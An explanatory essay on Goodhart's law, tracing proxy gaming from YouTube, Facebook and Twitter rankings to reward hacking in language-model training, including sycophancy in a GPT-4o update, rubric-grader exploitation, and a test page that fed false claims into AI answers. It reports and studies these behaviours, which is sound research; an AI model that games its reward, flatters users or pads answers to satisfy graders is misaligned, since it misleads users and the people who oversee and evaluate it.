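In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes, as a test, writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, with himself in first place. The page cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Hardly anyone else had written on the subject, so a single page could supply the whole answer. Doing the same for "best mattress" would be harder because many pages compete, but more people would try.

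### YouTube from clicks to surveys

At first, YouTube recommended videos people were likely to click on, and some uploaders attracted clicks with misleading titles and pictures. In 2012 it began to favour videos people spent more time watching. Someone who feels tricked usually leaves within seconds, so clickbait became less rewarding. Views immediately fell by 20%, the YouTube executive Cristos Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021).

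Google assumed that people who watched more YouTube videos were happier with what they had found. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) cites Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who argues that acting on this assumption rewarded conspiracy theories. A video that convinces people that the rest of the media is lying gives them a reason to stay on YouTube. The incentive is plausible, but its effect on what people watched is difficult to measure.

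Chaslot also collected 84,695 videos in one week of April 2019 and found that YouTube was recommending a video from the Russian state broadcaster RT alongside videos from an unusually large number of other channels. Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. But the algorithm could have produced the same pattern by overestimating the video's appeal, and only about 55,000 people watched it.

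Many creators made their videos longer after 2012, seemingly in response to the new signal. Advertising gave them another reason to do so, because until 2020 YouTube let creators place advertisements in the middle of a video only if it lasted at least ten minutes. A creator who stretched a six-minute recipe to ten and a half minutes might have wanted a better ranking, more advertising or both.

YouTube later began asking viewers in surveys to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube uses a model to predict everyone else's answers. The surveys can reveal when people regret what they watched, which viewing time alone can miss, as the model of impulsive and thoughtful selves shows. Creators would also struggle to fake responses, because they don't choose who receives a survey.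 They could still try to influence the prediction model's inputs.

In 2019 YouTube also began to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules, such as those promoting false cures. It reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to. That figure doesn't measure how much of the remaining viewing came from people looking for such videos.

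### Facebook's points for comments

To reduce clickbait, Facebook started in 2014 to measure how long people spent reading an article before they came back to Facebook, which made misleading headlines less effective. Some pages asked for responses directly, with posts such as "LIKE this if you're an Aries!", and in December 2017 Facebook began to demote those posts too.

The next month Facebook announced a larger change. People were posting and commenting less, and the company wanted its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (2021), Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal* use internal documents to describe the points system. A like was worth 1 point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, or a reshare without added text was worth 5. A substantial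 comment was worth 30. Facebook then adjusted these points based on how closely the people were connected.

Before those adjustments, a holiday photo with 1,000 likes would earn 1,000 points, while a post that started an argument and drew 40 long comments would earn 1,200. Comments take more effort than likes, so they are harder to fake and probably show more interest. But people also write long comments when they are furious, and none of the points depended on whether a conversation benefited anyone.

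Publishers and politicians noticed the change. An internal Facebook report described a Polish political party whose social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. This is stronger evidence than a rise in angry posts alone would be, because the team explained why its posts had become more negative. But it is only one party's account, and politicians may find it convenient to blame an algorithm for their own choices.

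Facebook revised the weights several times, according to *Five points for anger, one for a "like"* (2021) by Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the *Washington Post*. It cut all reactions to 4 points in 2018 and to 1.5 in April 2020. By then its data scientists had found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. In September 2020 Facebook cut the angry reaction to 0 and set the heart and the sad face at 2.

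After Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction when ranking posts, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and they used Facebook as much as before. In this case, removing a signal improved the proxy with no apparent harm to the company. The engineers could have tested its removal much earlier, but they had originally given every reaction the same weight because they thought any strong response showed interest.

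### Ranking by what people say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited about 800 people and used a browser extension to collect roughly 20 tweets for each. Half came from the top of the person's personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement, such as likes and replies. The other half were the latest tweets from accounts the person followed. People rated the tweets without being told which list each came from.

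Among the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological list. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological list. Engagement was therefore a reasonable proxy for what people wanted in general, but a poor one for politics.

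The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the tweets they had said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's feed, but also fewer tweets from the other political side, so ranking by stated preference may strengthen echo chambers. This is a drawback for someone who thinks citizens should hear their opponents, though not for someone who only wants a pleasant feed. Neither engagement nor the ratings measured exposure to opposing views.

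The experiment rearranged about 20 existing tweets, which nobody had written to do well in the new ranking. If a platform adopted the new ranking, people would start to write posts that readers approve of in a survey, and these might be kinder or merely flattering. People might also rate posts dishonestly once they knew their ratings affected what others saw.

In March 2025 the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, proposed that platforms rank by a broader target, "long-term user value", meaning what people would want on reflection and with the future in mind. Its report, *Better Feeds*, doesn't give a formula for this. It recommends that platforms publish the signals they use and their weights, disclose how they measure long-term value, and run experiments in which some users keep the old design for a year or more.

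Publishing the weights would help outsiders find mistakes like Facebook's weighting of the angry reaction, but it would also show spammers which signals to fake. The year-long experiments help catch changes that raise clicks at first but drive people away months later.

Experiments that compare two groups of users would still miss part of the effect. Suppose a platform gives 99% of its users a new ranking that rewards arguments and leaves 1% on the old one. Political parties and publishers will write for the 99%, and the other 1% will see many of the same angry posts. The new ranking could look almost harmless in the comparison even if it had made everyone's feed worse. To measure the full effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole country or language at once, so that the people who write the posts have a reason to change what they write.

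## What happens when AI models are trained on many signals at once?

AI developers have much the same problem as search engineers. They train a model to do well on a proxy, and when one signal turns out to be easy to game, they often add another. Experiments show that extra signals can reduce gaming but can also make a model worse at its main task.

### How training uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to a prompt, a program gives each answer a score called a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check such as software tests, from a model judge, or from a *reward model*, which developers train to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these as ways of compressing what people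 want into a simple score. A valid proof and an invented argument can therefore get the same reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models to predict its labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and checked the results with the gold one.

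The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. In the simplest method, a language model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score then followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has shifted the answers away from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how soon the improvement reverses. (Formally, d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that would raise the proxy score but lower the gold score. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

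Larger reward models and more labelled pairs gave better gold scores. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 experiments did not yield a formula for the effect of more data. It also cites work that found the same rise and fall in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

Random noise alone probably doesn't explain the fall in the gold score. Independent, bell-shaped errors would slow the score's rise but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors had some other distribution or the relationship between the two scores changed as optimisation went on.

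### Averaging several reward models

One way to reduce errors is to score each answer with several reward models and take the average. Suppose each of k models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The sum of their errors has a variance of kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the variance shrinks towards zero as k grows. Otherwise it can never fall below rσ². The table gives the variance as a fraction of that of a single model:

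| Correlation between errors | 1 model | 5 models | 25 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

If the errors of different reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four extra models with the first removes 40% of the error variance, and the next 20 remove only another 8%. Adding models doesn't reduce a bias they all share, such as scoring long answers too highly. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on a growing group of reward models converges on the behavior that best fits their average, including any bias in that average.

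Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested such groups, called ensembles, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models at each size had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest ones agreed with the human choice about 71% of the time. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

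The reward models therefore made different mistakes despite their similar accuracy, so averaging their scores should help. Ensembles of five did outperform single models. The best ensembles combined separately pretrained models, whose errors were less alike, but they took much more compute to train. Using the lowest of the five scores, so that any one model could mark an answer down, generally worked less well than using the mean or the median.

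Some gaming survived because all five models made the same mistake. Training a model to write factually accurate summaries made them too short, while training it for overall summary quality made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused stock answer formats. All the members of an ensemble had learned from the same human judgements, so different random seeds couldn't remove a misleading pattern in those judgements.

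### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Developers also combine rewards that measure different things. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days.

OpenAI trains its models on many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy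 in check".

An invented example shows how this could happen. Someone asks a model for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 7 on the primary reward and 4 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 6.7 to 5.4. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 6.2 to 6.1, although the primary reward scores haven't changed.

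OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the thumbs signal may not have caused most of the problem. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

The tests before release also missed the problem. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that OpenAI had added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have confirmed their suspicion. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to let problems like this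 block a release even when the metrics look good.

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended questions in fields such as medicine, developers increasingly write a separate rubric for each prompt, or have a language model write it. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is a weighted share:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

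Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets. A rubric might give 5 points for warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, 3 for advising them to ask a pharmacist and 2 for suggesting an alternative. An answer that does the first two earns 8 of the 10 points, for a score of 0.8.

A rubric shows what the reward is for, which is hard to find out from a reward model. But a model trained on a rubric can still game it if the judge credits an answer with something it doesn't contain, or if the rubric omits something important. For example, the answer above would still earn 0.8 if it also recommended a dangerous dose.

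Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger OpenAI model. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the grading but was not used in training. On individual criteria, the weaker grader agreed with the panel's majority 83% of the time in medicine and 76% in science. The stronger grader agreed 92% of the time in both.

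Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They counted a credit as false only if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. These are low estimates because all three panel members had to agree.

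The graders often gave false credit when a criterion required two things and the answer included only one, such as a warning about kidney damage but not stomach bleeding. In other cases they inferred a claim that the answer never made, or accepted something on the same general topic. The weak grader gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the mix of these errors was nearly the same.

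The weak grader's mistakes also affected the model's score on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics that doctors wrote. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the score was still rising at the end of training.

### A grader with a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which biases a grader has or when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding a bias themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature. The feature was a set of favoured words, a phrase of blessing, a particular layout or praise for the answer itself.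 A larger Qwen model judged both the quality of the answer and whether it had the feature.

Each bias was tested on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to collect the bonus while its ordinary score stalled or fell. On the instruction-following tasks, this began around step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for layout and step 478 for self-praise. At the start of training, good answers were slightly more likely than bad ones to contain the favoured words, but less likely to contain self-praise. Training on quality may therefore have made the favoured words more common and so helped the model find that bonus sooner. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule.

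Training on medical questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Training with the bonus for favoured words still raised the score, but only to 44.4, so a biased grader can reduce the benefit of training without making the model worse than before.

No gaming appeared in the other two cases, blessings in the instruction-following tasks and layout in the medical ones. The researchers suspect this is because the model hardly ever produced these features. If so, it might have found them with longer training, and a short trial could make a grader look safer than it is.

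### What the rubric leaves out

Better grading doesn't help with a quality that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's medical answers from before and after it was trained with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

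On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% went to criteria about being correct or leaving something out. If nine of ten equally weighted criteria reward content and one rewards making no false claims, adding a paragraph that meets two more content criteria but introduces a false claim raises the reward by 0.1.

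This is what the theory of omitted qualities would predict, but the study didn't change the rubrics to test that explanation. The comparison without a rubric also relied on model judges. They rated conciseness as one of five qualities, which may have made length count for more than it would with a patient. Even so, a drop in factual correctness is a serious defect in medical advice. The rise in HealthBench scores under the strong grader doesn't contradict this drop, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight also rewards answers for containing something.

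Using a strong grader still helped. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 0.95 after training with the strong grader and by 2.26 with the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 with the strong grader and by 1.65 with the weak one.

Developers can also look for missing criteria before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent writes bad answers that get full marks and another repairs the rubric. Suppose a rubric for "What is the capital of France?" checks only that the answer names Paris. An answer that puts Paris in Asia would get full marks, so the second agent adds a criterion on location. A repair counts only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing agent approves the new wording. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

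The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. Models trained with them did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can only repair faults that one agent thinks of and another recognises as serious, so it would probably miss a misconception that all the agents share.

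### Leaving out criteria at random

Another approach is to keep the rubric but vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a new random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. They score all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores are comparable.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on other questions, using both that grader and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores showed the familiar rise and fall. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, they peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted mostly of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

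Dropout slowed the decline. These are the stronger judge's scores for that model:

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Late scores improved by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, while peak scores rose by about 2 points in science and hardly changed in medicine. Dropping 60% was slightly worse than dropping nothing. A rival method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, perhaps because the model was learning to game those criteria. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

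Dropout probably works differently from an inspector who picks a subject at random, though the two look similar. Randomly dropping criteria adds noise to training without changing, on average, which answers it favours. The noise is greatest for answers that score higher because of one criterion. An answer that is better on many criteria still scores higher whichever ones remain, so training reinforces it more steadily. The researchers offer this as an intuition and have not established the mechanism.

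Randomly dropping criteria has less effect when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Dropping them as a group removes that reward half the time, and this gave better results in both subjects.

Developers could also stop training earlier. The ordinary science run peaked at 67.5, well above the late average of 57.4 with dropout. Developers need a better measure than the training score to find the peak, but the stronger judge cost about 20 times as much as the training grader. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of the point where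 the panel's score peaked.

Dropout can't reward a quality that the rubric omits. Both judges in the dropout study also graded answers against rubrics, so the study would have missed much of the harm that appeared when Mahmoud's panel judged answers without the rubric.

### When an easy reward displaces a hard one

Rewards can also interfere with each other even when each one measures exactly what it is supposed to. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) studied a model that earns one point for a correct answer and one for a brief answer. A program can check both, and many users want both. The model can earn the point for brevity every time, but on hard problems it earns the point for correctness only sometimes.

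In a simplified version of their model, there are two ways to answer a maths problem. Guessing always gives a brief answer, which is correct 10% of the time. Working through the problem gives a correct answer 91% of the time and a brief one 10% of the time. The expected rewards are:

guessing: 1 + 0.10 = 1.10

working: 0.91 + 0.10 = 1.01

Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, training on the sum of the two rewards eventually settles on guessing, even if it starts out strongly biased toward working. The same holds for any other rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit when only one is earned.

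Guessing would be the right choice for someone who cared about brevity as much as correctness. The result is a failure only because the developers care more about correctness, and the sum doesn't reflect that. An obvious remedy is to give correctness 90% of the weight, so that working scores 0.83 and guessing scores 0.19.

Giving brevity a small weight is an unreliable remedy with GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is brief. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the brief answer's reward is 0.0875 above the average and the standard deviation is 0.033, so its adjusted reward is about 2.65. With a weight of 1, both figures are ten times larger, so the adjusted reward is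 the same. On problems the model can't yet solve, reducing the weight therefore doesn't reduce the incentive to be brief.

The proposed solution is a gate, which pays for brevity only if the answer is correct. If P is 1 for a correct answer and A is 1 for a brief one (and both are otherwise 0), then:

reward = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct brief answer 1. In the example above, guessing earns an average of 0.10 and working earns 0.505. Brevity adds to the reward only when the answer is correct, so the model gains nothing by giving up on correctness.

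Li and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems, with a brevity reward for answers under 200 tokens. Their main measure is pass@4, the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct:

| Reward used in training | pass@4 | Average length in tokens | Share of answers both correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 |
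| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 |
| Sum of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Lower of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

The gated model solved 58.1% of the problems in four attempts, compared with 22.0% for the model trained on the sum, whose nine-token answers were guesses with no working. The gated model scored about five percentage points lower than a model trained on correctness alone, but its answers were 44% shorter.

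Giving the model the lower of the two rewards also failed. This suggests that multiplying rewards can fail too, because the lower of two yes-or-no rewards equals their product. A correct but long answer gets no reward, so training does little to encourage the model to keep working through problems. A gate treats the two rewards differently, so the model can first learn to be correct and then to be brief.

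The results were similar for programming, with a reward for fast code. Qwen3-4B solved 45.9% of the problems within four attempts before training, 35.0% after training on the sum and 59.5% after training with the gate. It is easy to write a program that runs quickly but gives the wrong output. The researchers also trained models on three rewards at once, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. Rubric dropout failed in that test, and the models earned both easy rewards at the expense of correctness.

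A gate requires developers to decide which reward comes first. Li's team automated this choice by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changed the model least, on the theory that learning an easy trick tends to change a model a lot. This method picked correctness every time, but nothing guarantees that it always will. It also assumes one main goal, while a medical answer has to be both accurate and safe. The gate also depends on the first reward being hard to cheat, so an agent that can cheat the software tests would earn both rewards.

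### Training for the worst plausible target

Averaging, dropout and gates all work with the signals developers already have. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead assume that the true reward is unknown but has a given correlation with the proxy. They measure this correlation over the behaviour of a trusted *reference policy*, such as the system before training. Many possible rewards have this correlation, and their method trains the system to do as well as possible under whichever one gives it the lowest score.

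If both rewards are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst case has a formula:

true gain ≥ c × (proxy gain) − √(1 − c²) × √(shift − (proxy gain)²)

The shift measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference policy's. It is the average squared change in how often the system does each thing, relative to how often the reference policy does it. If c is 0.6, a cautious policy with a proxy gain of 1 and a shift of 1.25 has a true gain of at least 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. A bolder policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a shift of 8 might have a true gain as low as 1.2 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.4. Ordinary training would choose the bolder policy because its proxy gain is higher, but this method chooses the cautious one because its guaranteed true gain is higher.

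Liu's team tested the method in simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, in a toy game about watering tomatoes, and on a language model. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy omitted political costs, which counted as much as infections in the true reward. The new method had better worst-case results than an earlier one that also penalises departures from the reference policy, but its results on the true reward were only competitive. In the language model test, an ensemble of reward models improved the true reward only slightly and had a lower worst-case result.

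The guarantee depends on c, which developers can't measure without knowing the true reward. Liu's team tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, but they acknowledge there is no principled way to choose. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't measure how good or bad that behaviour is. And if the proxy is poor, the method allows little improvement. With c at 0.1, even the cautious policy's true gain could be as low as −0.4, so in the worst case it would be better to leave the system unchanged.

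## Does an ever richer proxy turn into the target?

When someone finds a way to game a proxy, its designers usually fix the proxy, and then someone finds another way. Marinos considered the hope that, in web search, each fix would remove a way to cheat until faking a good page took spammers as much work as writing one. Advanced spam would then be as good as real content, and search engines would have reached the target without defining it.

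Something like this can happen with exams. In the comments on *nostalgebraist*, a 2020 post by Kaj_Sotala on the forum LessWrong, one reader recalls confessing to a professor that they passed courses by studying only the kinds of problem that came up in past exams. The professor didn't mind, and said that a well-designed exam allows only cheating so intelligent that the cheater could have passed fairly.

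### Does faking ever cost as much as quality?

The hope rests on four premises:

- Repairs last, so that cheating gets more expensive and stays expensive.
- Designers notice the cheating that remains.
- Whoever judges the work can afford the checks.
- Once faking costs more than supplying quality, people supply quality.

The last premise is reasonable for people who only want a high score. David Manheim relies on it in a comment on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019), where he argues that a good enough proxy can make cheating harder than pursuing the real goal. But repairs to a proxy can also make honest work more expensive. Suppose an honest mattress review costs $500, because the reviewer has to buy and test the mattress, and an invented review costs $20. A search engine then starts to favour reviews with original photographs and measurements, which add $40 to the cost of an honest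 review and cost $500 to fake convincingly. An honest review now costs $540 and a fake one $520, so faking is still cheaper.

Repairs don't always last, either. If a spammer can later generate the photographs and measurements with AI for $1, the cost of faking falls from $520 to $21, and those two repairs become almost worthless.

Designers may also fail to notice that a proxy needs repair. An invented mattress review can read just like an honest one, and buyers may not learn that it was false until the mattress sags two years later. Repairs stop when designers can no longer tell good work from bad, which may be long before the work is good. Exams have an advantage because students have to solve problems to get marks for solving them. The hope that a richer proxy will turn into the target is therefore more plausible when people have to demonstrate a quality than when they only have to report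 it.

Marinos doubted that the judge could afford the checks, because a spammer can put far more work into a page than a search engine can put into judging it. If an engine spends a hundredth of a cent on each of 10 billion pages, it spends $1 million in total. A spammer who spends $50 on one page spends 500,000 times as much on it as the engine does. But the engine doesn't have to divide its budget equally. Spam earns money only if people visit it, so the engine could spend another $1 million checking the million most visited pages at $1 each.

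It can also deter spammers with random checks. If it thoroughly checks 1% of sites a year and removes cheating sites that each earn $2,000, the expected cost of cheating is $20 a year. One of Marinos's readers thought owners of profitable sites would be reluctant to risk their whole income for a slightly higher ranking. Marinos replied that they could test their tricks on throwaway sites first.

He also argued that the repairs could make the proxy match the target only if processing power were unlimited. A program with that much power could evaluate the target itself instead of the proxy, provided someone had defined the target.

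### Can designers list everything they want?

Designers could try to find the omissions before anyone exploits them. A contributor to LessWrong has argued that people blame Goodhart's law for problems they create by using the word "good" to cover several wishes they haven't spelled out. If a car dealer pays staff for each car sold, the staff may sell cars at a loss. The dealer could have prevented this by rewarding profit as well. The contributor advises imagining how a goal could be met in a horrifying way, then adding the variable that would rule it out.

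This was a response to the AI alignment essay *Why Agent Foundations?*, which argues that things that look good to people usually are good, but this stops being true when someone optimises hard for looks. One of its examples is food arranged for photographs, which is awkward to eat and tastes mediocre. The contributor replied that anyone who also wanted tasty food should have said so.

One critic answered that people have been trying to find the hidden variables in "good" for thousands of years. They might agree on the first nine and then fail to anticipate the 184th, which matters only in combination with two others nobody had thought to mention. Even temperature, a much simpler idea, took centuries to define. The problem remains if the word "good" is avoided. Another critic restated the essay's claim without it, saying that everyday judgements based on appearance are usually accurate but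 become less so when someone optimises for them.

The advice is still useful, and AI developers have improved rubrics by having one model search for omissions. But each added variable addresses only failures that someone has thought of. A car salesperson judged on both sales and this year's profit can raise both by hiding faults from buyers. In a widely told story, a Soviet nail factory made tiny nails when planners counted them and huge ones when planners weighed them. Planners who specified both number and weight could still have received brittle nails.

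### How much damage can one mistake do?

Even a proxy with a complete list of variables can fail. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every quality people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. In their example, an AI that runs a restaurant is designed to increase both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can serve 100 meals with a satisfaction score of 8, or 400 terrible meals with a score of 0. If a point of satisfaction is worth 50 meals, the first option is better, by 500 to 400. If the designers mistakenly set it at ten meals, the second option scores higher, by 400 to 180.

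Their theorem concerns outcomes in which no quality can rise without another falling. For any such outcome, some proxy counts every quality and ranks that outcome first. So if people would hate one of these outcomes, designers could include everything that matters in the proxy and still get that outcome.

Cross and colleagues also ask how accurate a proxy must be before it is safe to maximise. They call a proxy catastrophic if increasingly powerful optimisation of it eventually reduces what people value to its lowest possible level. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. If a proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash, an AI that maximises it will crash the trains. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and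 maximising a proxy that is right about all but one of them could still cause a crash.

In a world with finitely many outcomes, none of which people consider perfect, a proxy can be catastrophic even if it misjudges only one outcome. If some outcomes are perfect, there is a little more room for error, because a catastrophic proxy must misjudge all of them as well as the worst outcome. In a continuous world, however small a share of outcomes the proxy is allowed to get badly wrong, it can still be catastrophic by giving its highest scores to a narrow range around the worst one.

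These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that anyone is likely to build one. Cross and colleagues call the proxy in their continuous proof "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with what people want. To estimate the danger, they would need to know how likely training is to produce each proxy. Real proxies do give high scores to some worthless inputs, though. GPT-4 gave its highest relevance grade to about a quarter of the passages made of random words plus the query, and nobody had designed it to do that.

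Cross and colleagues suggest optimising less hard, for example with a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the highest-scoring share of actions. If an AI wrongly ranks a disastrous action first out of 1,000, a maximiser will always choose it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% will choose it 1% of the time. Over 1,000 such choices, though, the quantilizer would still almost certainly cause a disaster.

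### Recursive Goodhart's law

These arguments assume that there is a true target to compare the proxy with. The blogger nostalgebraist, whose argument Kaj_Sotala shared, pointed out that anyone who says a proxy has led to worse results needs a standard for judging results, and that standard is likely to have Goodhart problems of its own. For instance, an invented example in which a cautious strategy earns more money than an aggressive one treats money as the true target. Kaj_Sotala called this problem "recursive Goodhart's law" in the title of the post.

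In the discussion of *nostalgebraist*, Brendan Long objected that a goal can be clear even if nobody can measure it. For example, a charity that promises to reduce official COVID-19 cases could bribe people not to report them, but a donor who wants fewer actual cases still has a clear goal. Kaj_Sotala replied that wanting fewer actual cases is probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that if we keep asking what each goal is for, we may reach one that isn't well defined. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, added that when people write down a "true goal" and a proxy, they have probably written down two proxies of different quality.

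Another reader suggested that the true goal at the end of the chain of proxies might be a function with millions or billions of terms, too complicated for anyone to read. Manheim thought this assumed too much consistency in what people want. A child in a sweet shop who has $1 and wants everything will be unhappy whatever they buy, and no choice of measure will change that.

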